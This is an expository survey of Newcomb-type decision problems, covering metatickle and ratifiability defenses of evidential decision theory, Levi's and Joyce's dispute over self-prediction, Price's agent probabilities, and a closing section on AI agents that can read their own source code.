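Newcomb's problem, the smoking case and the prisoner's dilemma all have a dominant act, which has the highest expected utility once the correlation is gone. Sobel thinks this feature misled people, and that nobody would have tried the metatickle defense if cases without a dominant act had been familiar from the start.

In Sobel's own case, someone at a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, and so has decided not to go to the lobby. They also believe that they are suggestible, and that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. They are nearly sure that if they change their mind and go, the signal will have influenced them. Sobel only ranks the outcomes, so the numbers here are illustrative.

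| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Let the probability of popcorn be 0.01 overall, 0.9 if the person goes and 0.001 if they stay. The values are:

- evidential: going 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, staying 0.001 × (−2) = −0.002
- causal: going 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.8, staying 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02

The evidential rule therefore favors going and the causal rule favors staying. Sobel grants Eells that repeated reflection would eventually make the act independent of the state. But an evidential reasoner who sees that going has the higher value becomes more confident of going, and so more confident that there is popcorn. Reflection can end with the person assigning popcorn a probability of 0.9 whether they go or stay. Going is then worth 8 and staying −1.8 under both rules, so the person goes, despite having begun almost certain that the lobby was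 out of popcorn.

Jeffrey's rule fails here too. If the agent supposes they have decided to go, popcorn is likely whether or not they actually go, so going is ratifiable. If they suppose they have decided to stay, getting up anyway would still be a sign that the signal was at work, so going looks better and staying isn't ratifiable. Sobel considers these assumptions more natural than the ones van Fraassen needed.

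Eells's answer to the subliminal version is that a person who monitors their own deliberation can see that a calculation is pushing them toward the lobby, and would do so with or without a signal. Going is then poor evidence of popcorn, so the probability of popcorn given going should fall from 0.9 toward 0.01, and both rules favor staying.

This answer fails in a variant that Sobel mentions in passing, where the cinema's manager reliably predicts who will buy popcorn and stocks it for them. The manager can foresee the reasoner's calculation, so growing confidence in going really is evidence of popcorn. An evidential reasoner therefore goes, while a causal reasoner who starts from the same beliefs stays and becomes surer that the lobby is empty. The case refutes the claim that the two rules always lead reflective agents from the same starting point to the same act, but it does not refute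 that claim for problems with a dominant act, including Newcomb's. The evidential reasoner's mistake is less obvious in this variant, since they have good reason to expect popcorn if they go.

In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), Sobel argued that ideal evidential and causal reasoners would also hope for different things in some problems where somebody else acts, or where nobody does. These cases matter if a theory of rational choice should fit with a theory of what it is rational to want.

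### Skyrms's Nice Demon

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, generalized the difficulty. On his more exact definition, an act is ratifiable if it has the highest *causal* expected value, computed with the probabilities the agent would have after learning that they perform it. Confessing passes this test even when the prisoners' slips are correlated. But applying the definition requires identifying states that the agent cannot influence, which takes causal judgment. Skyrms observes that anyone who has made that judgment can more simply maximize causal expected value.

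He then asked whether the evidential and causal values of the acts must coincide as the agent reaches a decision. He proved that no coherent model of deliberation guarantees this from every coherent starting point if it changes the probabilities of states given acts continuously. Coherence here means that no series of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, can together guarantee a loss. Continuity rules out a sudden jump into agreement at the last moment.

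His proof uses a demon who predicts the agent's choice and arranges a reward for that choice. The first act earns a reward of 1 if the demon predicted it, the second earns 2 if the demon predicted that, and the agent gets nothing if the prediction is wrong. The agent begins 90% sure of doing the first act and certain that the demon is right.

The agent starts out giving a mistaken prediction probability zero, and must keep it at zero to remain coherent. If that probability could rise, a bettor could get from the agent, for free, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, and later sell it back at a profit. So throughout deliberation, the first act has an evidential value of 1 and the second has a value of 2. The causal values, however, depend on where deliberation ends.

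| | First act | Second act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential values throughout | 1 | 2 |
| Causal values if the agent settles on the first act | 1 | 0 |
| Causal values if the agent settles on the second act | 0 | 2 |

The two sets of values differ whichever act the agent settles on, but their rankings differ only if it is the first, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the two rules lead to different choices. The starting probabilities suggest that they do. The initial causal values are 0.9 for the first act and 0.2 for the second, so a causal reasoner becomes surer of the first act, while an evidential reasoner moves toward the second, as in the manager version of the popcorn case.

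Skyrms allows that a defender of agreement could reply that suitably rational agents shouldn't start with such probabilities. The proof does depend on the agent being certain that the demon makes no mistakes. If the agent assigns a small probability to a mistake, coherence no longer fixes the conditional probabilities, and deliberation of the kind Huttegger describes could bring them together. That could make the final values match, but it wouldn't ensure that evidential and causal reasoners act the same way.

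Newcomb's problem looks easier by comparison. Skyrms shows that agents who are sure they will maximize causal expected value, and know how they would break ties, must be sure from the outset that they will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, they must therefore give one-boxing a probability of zero. The probability of the million given one-boxing is then undefined, so the evidential rule can't favor one-boxing. But the argument assumes an agent who already follows the causal rule, so it doesn't help justify two-boxing on evidential grounds.

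### Whether causal theory needs metatickles too

In a 1985 paper, Eells also argued that the causal rule gives bad advice unless the agent attends to metatickles. Armendt discusses a simpler example that Eells and William Harper presented in 1987. An agent has three options, A, B and C, and a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not C |
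|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Let *p* be the agent's initial probability that the forecast was C. The causal values are 1 + 4*p* for A, 3 − *p* for B and 2 + 2*p* for C. B is best if *p* is below one-third, C if it is between one-third and one-half, and A if it is above one-half. Only B is ratifiable, because choosing A is a sign that the forecast was "not C", which makes B look better, and choosing C is a sign that the forecast was C, which makes A look better. Eells and Harper concluded that B is the right answer and that the causal rule goes wrong whenever it favors A or C.

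As a remedy, Eells wanted agents to take account of metatickles. According to Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), Harper wanted to add to the causal rule a ratifiability test and the mixed strategies of game theory, in which an agent leaves the choice to chance. The unaided evidential rule does no better in this example. With a nearly perfect predictor, it gives A a value of about 1, B about 3 and C about 4, so it always favors C.

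Armendt denies that the causal rule needs either remedy. An agent who learns something from their own deliberation should use it, and can do so by applying the causal rule to their new beliefs. An agent who learns nothing should act on the beliefs they have. He also denies that a correct choice has to be ratifiable, because being content with a choice after making it, though pleasant, isn't what makes it correct.

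An example from Schwarz, which builds on a point Skyrms made in 1984, supports him. A near-perfect predictor decides how much money to put in a black box and a white box. If it predicts that the agent will open one of them, it puts at least a dollar in that box and more in the other. The agent can also decline both boxes and receive one cent, and if the predictor foresees this, it leaves both boxes empty. Declining is the only ratifiable option, yet an agent who opens either box can expect at least a dollar.

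Even an agent who monitors their deliberation may not arrive at B. Suppose the agent starts with *p* at 0.4, keeps shifting toward whichever act has the highest causal value, and adjusts *p* to match their probability of choosing C. They lean toward C until *p* passes one-half, then toward A until it falls back, and settle at an equal probability of choosing each. At that point A and C are each worth 3, while B is worth 2.5.

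## Whether deliberating agents may treat their own choice as evidence

Every model of deliberation described so far gives the agent a probability for each act they might still choose. Isaac Levi thought that agents should have no such probabilities. In his phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. If he is right, Eells's agent can't learn anything from predicting that they will probably take one box, because they shouldn't be making that prediction while they decide.

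### Levi's betting argument

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from bets. Suppose a diner can have soup or salad and prefers soup, and a friend offers a bet that pays $10 if the diner chooses soup and nothing otherwise. The diner can choose a dish and accept or refuse the bet as a single package, and soup with the bet is better than soup without it at any price below $10. The bet's fair price is therefore $10. If fair prices measure probabilities, the diner is certain of choosing soup.

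Levi adds that people choosing among options must regard each of them as a serious possibility. A diner who is certain of choosing soup no longer regards salad as a serious possibility, so soup is the only option left. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the options open to an agent would always be exactly those that a theory of choice permits, and the theory would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi concluded that agents should not assign probabilities to their options while deliberating. He thought such probabilities would be useless for deciding, though not impossible or inconsistent to assign.

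Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that someone who doubted whether they would carry out the act would hesitate to pay full price for the bet. Levi answered that to treat "soup with the bet" as an option, a person must already be sure that choosing it will bring it about. People without that confidence may predict their own behavior, as they would anyone else's, but they aren't deciding. This answer also creates a problem for Jeffrey, whose test of ratifiability requires some chance that an agent will choose one act and perform another.

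Forecasts of one's own acts can also be self-defeating. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a blog post, describes Bob, who wants to do the opposite of whatever a machine predicts. If Bob sees the prediction, either it will be wrong or he will fail to defy it. Bob could even be his own predictor, both good at predicting his acts and inclined to defy those predictions.

In Newcomb's problem, Levi's thesis strengthens his earlier complaint that the share of forecasts that come true doesn't settle how likely each forecast is given each choice. To work that out, the agent needs a probability *q* that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and *q* then fixes the probability of the choice itself. If 90% of each kind of forecast comes true:

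P(one box) = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

The agent must consider themselves 50% likely to take one box when *q* is one-half, and about 10% likely when *q* is 1 in 10,000. Levi held that a problem requiring such probabilities is not a proper decision problem, so evidential and causal decision theory don't really conflict over it.

This leaves some versions of the puzzle unresolved. The theories Levi accepts still use the probability of a result given an act, and people can assign that probability without any view about what they will do. A doctor can know how likely a drug is to work without knowing whether the patient will take it. If the agent simply knows that nearly all one-boxers found the million, these theories favor taking one box.

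Eells's argument is affected more because its first step requires agents to have probabilities for their own acts. In that step, an agent who knows their own beliefs and desires judges the act equally likely with or without the common cause. Eells could start instead from the claim that the act is no evidence of the common cause for such an agent, but that is what the step was meant to prove.

### Joyce's defense of self-prediction

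In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, Joyce (2002) replied that causal decision theory does not require agents to predict their own acts. This is plainly true in Newcomb's problem, where the causal rule favors taking both boxes whatever the agent expects. It is less clear in Death in Damascus, where the better act depends partly on what the traveler expects to do.

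Joyce also defended self-prediction directly, and *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out his case at length. Joyce agreed that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a bad argument, but he held that we only need to keep the probabilities of acts out of the calculation of their expected utility to block it. He thought Levi's bets show that these probabilities are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

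Joyce thought we also need agents' beliefs about their own decisions to explain how deliberation produces an act. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident of deciding on it, and once they are certain, they have decided. Believing something more firmly because one likes it is ordinarily wishful thinking. But a belief about one's own decision is self-fulfilling, so as the agent's confidence in it grows, so does the evidence for it.

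Joyce later defended "evidential autonomy", the view that free agents may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do while they are deliberating. A diner who has ordered soup every day for a year need not conclude that they will order it today. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) used this idea against Jeffrey's later claim that Newcomb problems are not decision problems. He argued that agents facing the boxes can believe what they want about their own choice, so the choice is genuine and the problem remains a counterexample to the evidential rule.

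Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. They compare Joyce with Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed measuring people's beliefs by the gambles they accept. On Ramsey's approach, offering the diner a bet that they will order soup just adds a prize for ordering it. The diner's response may show what they want, but not what they expect. Ramsey kept intentions separate from beliefs, while Joyce counts a strengthening intention as partly a belief, and so finds probabilities of acts in every deliberation. Alan Hájek is less conciliatory. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), he rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's thesis and proposes several uses for the probabilities Levi wanted to ban.

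Liu and Price are persuasive about Levi and Joyce, but Eells's argument depends instead on what the choice would indicate about the prediction. Ramsey noted that people can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without any definite degree of belief in *p*. So an agent can stop forecasting their choice and still think that taking one box would be excellent evidence that the million is in the box.

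### Seidenfeld's objections and the infallible predictor

Teddy Seidenfeld, whom Levi credited with pushing him toward his thesis, also criticized Eells directly. One of his objections was that the result of one's own calculation is not new evidence in the Bayesian sense. Bayesians revise their probabilities when they learn a new fact, and an ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from what they believe. Eells's agent instead revises its probabilities after calculating and noticing a leaning toward one box.

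Huttegger accepts that deliberation is "pure thinking" with no outside input, but holds that it can still leave the agent better informed, because each change in what they expect to do bears on how likely the million is to be there. This fairly describes an agent who is still working things out, but it fits less well with Huttegger's answer to Lewis, which appealed to idealized agents.

Seidenfeld also objected that too much self-knowledge leaves nothing to decide. People who know their beliefs, their desires and their rule of choice can work out what they will do. Every other act then has probability zero, and the probability of the million given such an act is undefined. Eells's agent therefore has to know enough that the choice is no longer evidence, without being able to predict it.

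If the predictor is infallible, nobody can be in that position. Levi had raised this case, and Seidenfeld argued that no metatickle can lower the reliability of a predictor whom the agent knows to be infallible. With M again for the presence of the million and T for the agent's self-knowledge, as long as T leaves both acts possible:

P(M | one box & T) = 1 and P(M | both boxes & T) = 0

One box is then worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000, however well the agent knows themselves.

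Eells could set infallible predictors aside as unrealistic, but very good ones cause a similar difficulty. If self-knowledge screens off the choice from the prediction, then among people with the same beliefs and desires, the predictor can do no better than always forecast the more common choice, and it will be wrong whenever someone makes the other one. If the predictor errs once in 1,000 cases, the average probability of people's less likely choice can be at most 0.001. The better the predictor, the closer Eells's agents must come to knowing their choice before they make it.

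The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some theorists consider one-boxing plainly rational when the prediction is certain to be right, because the agent is then choosing between a million and a thousand. Sobel disagreed in his 1994 book, arguing that a one-boxer is sure to get the million but would still have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed presents a case with the same structure but no predictor, in which Billy makes Suzie choose between two bets on a proposition P.

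| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P states that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. The causal rule still recommends Bet 1, because Suzie can't change the past and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. She is therefore certain to lose if she follows the rule, and Ahmed concludes that the rule is wrong.

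Introspection won't make the evidential rule favor Bet 1, because Suzie's choice settles whether P is true whatever else she knows about herself. A causal theorist could answer, as Sobel does about the boxes, that a Suzie who took Bet 2 would have won $10 by taking Bet 1. But then we must imagine her doing something that the past caused her not to do, which is harder to accept than a predictor making a mistake.

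### Price's agent probabilities

Huw Price proposed a different way for evidential reasoners to reach the causal answer, beginning with "Against Causal Decision Theory" (1986). He held that from the agent's own standpoint, a free act is not evidence about its causal past. The frequency of the gene among smokers describes smoking as an observer sees it, whereas the person deciding whether to smoke is settling whether the act will happen. In the opening smoking example, someone who treats the act as independent of the gene puts the risk of cancer at 25.5% either way. Smoking is then worth −24.5 and abstaining −25.5, so the evidential rule favors smoking even if the person feels no tickle and has no special knowledge of their own desires.

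In 1991 Price used the same idea to improve theories that define causation in terms of probability, under which a mere correlation can wrongly count as a cause. Two years later Peter Menzies and Price called probabilities assessed from the agent's perspective "agent probabilities".

Price, in *The practical arrow*, connects the idea with Ramsey's 1929 remark that a present volition of ours is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event", although other people, or we at a later time, may treat it as a sign of the past. In Price's illustration, a Berliner's choice of a particular doughnut may be a sign that she grew up in the city. An angel watching her, hoping that she is a native, can sensibly hope that she picks that doughnut. But it would be absurd for her to pick it in order to have had a Berlin childhood.

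But the Berliner presumably knows where she grew up, so she couldn't learn anything about it from her choice of doughnut, whereas the agent facing the boxes does not know whether the million is there.

Joyce cites Price's view with approval, but evidential autonomy is a weaker claim. It allows agents to ignore evidence about which act they will choose. Price's view also requires them to ignore what the act, once chosen, would indicate about the past. Joyce can't accept this stronger claim while treating Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to the evidential rule, since the rule favors taking one box only if doing so is evidence of the million. Price's claim is hard to defend when the agent knows that the choices of other careful deliberators have matched the predictions.

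### When a choice may count as a cause

Price's later view deals with such cases by making the agent's standpoint part of what causation is. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) starts from Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought people's beliefs should normally follow the chances they know, but he allowed an exception for evidence like that from a reliable crystal ball. Someone who sees in the ball that a fair coin will land heads may bet on heads.

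Lewis made no such exception for causation, and would take both boxes however reliable the predictor was. Price finds this hard to combine with the exception for chance, because Newcomb's problem also gives the agent unusual evidence about outcomes, in this case evidence that depends on the act. Ned Hall had suggested dropping the exception for chance. If crystal balls work, then the coin's chances are strange, and belief can still follow them. Price treats causation the same way. If taking one box is evidence of the million even from the agent's own standpoint, the agent should regard it as bringing the million about.

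The causal rule then also favors one box. Price draws this conclusion only for what he calls "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. In realistic cases, such as the smoking gene, he sides with the causal theorists and thinks evidential reasoners should too. So Price also gets the two rules to agree, but with some predictors they agree on taking one box, which Eells was trying to avoid.

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, support this view with Michael Dummett's 1954 example. A man finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to keep saying "Click!" Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes staying silent the dominant act.

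They then ask why saying "Click!" should not count as a way of preventing bills. A causal theorist may insist that causes never come after their effects, but must explain why that principle should govern what people do when the habit keeps working. The theorist may instead define a cause as something it is rational to use as a means. In that case we can't use the causal rule to decide whether to say "Click!", because we would need to know whether saying it was rational before we knew whether it prevented bills.

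Price and Liu acknowledge the obvious reply, that on each occasion the man could have kept his tuppence and still found no bill. Dummett's answer was that ordinary reasoning about what would have happened is a poor guide in such cases, which brings the argument back to the stalemate Horgan declared. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends the causal side more generally, arguing that decisions made with foreknowledge create no new problem for causal theory. He says some of the apparent problems are instead problems for theories about how to suppose that things had gone differently.

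Dummett also required that the pattern have no ordinary causal explanation. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Eells discussed, the pattern does have one, because a common cause produces both the choice and the prediction. If we accept Dummett's condition, a predictor who works from people's psychology is more like the smoking gene than the envelopes, and the case for one-boxing applies only to predictors whose success has no ordinary causal explanation.

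### Artificial agents and the smoking lesion

Writers on artificial agents usually replace the gene with a brain lesion. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post, imagines an AI that can access its own source code, which sounds like the self-knowledge Eells wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky connects this self-knowledge to Eells in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He writes that an agent that can observe that its utility function favors smoking already knows it has the gene, and he calls this Eells's "tickle". Another post, *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, replies that the tickle defense does not apply to the standard medical case and shows nothing interesting where it does.

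Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss the lesion alongside Newcomb's problem. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky gives the causal answer in a similar common-cause case but takes one box in Newcomb's problem because, he argues, the act and the prediction depend on the same computation.

An agent with access to its own code meets only some of Eells's premises. It can learn its desires by reading its utility function, but Eells also assumed that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires, and a predictor with a copy of the program can forecast from the whole decision procedure. The agent can also have the code without knowing what it will output. Until it finishes the computation, its choice is still evidence of what the predictor found by running the program first, and once it has finished, as Seidenfeld objected, it has nothing left to decide.
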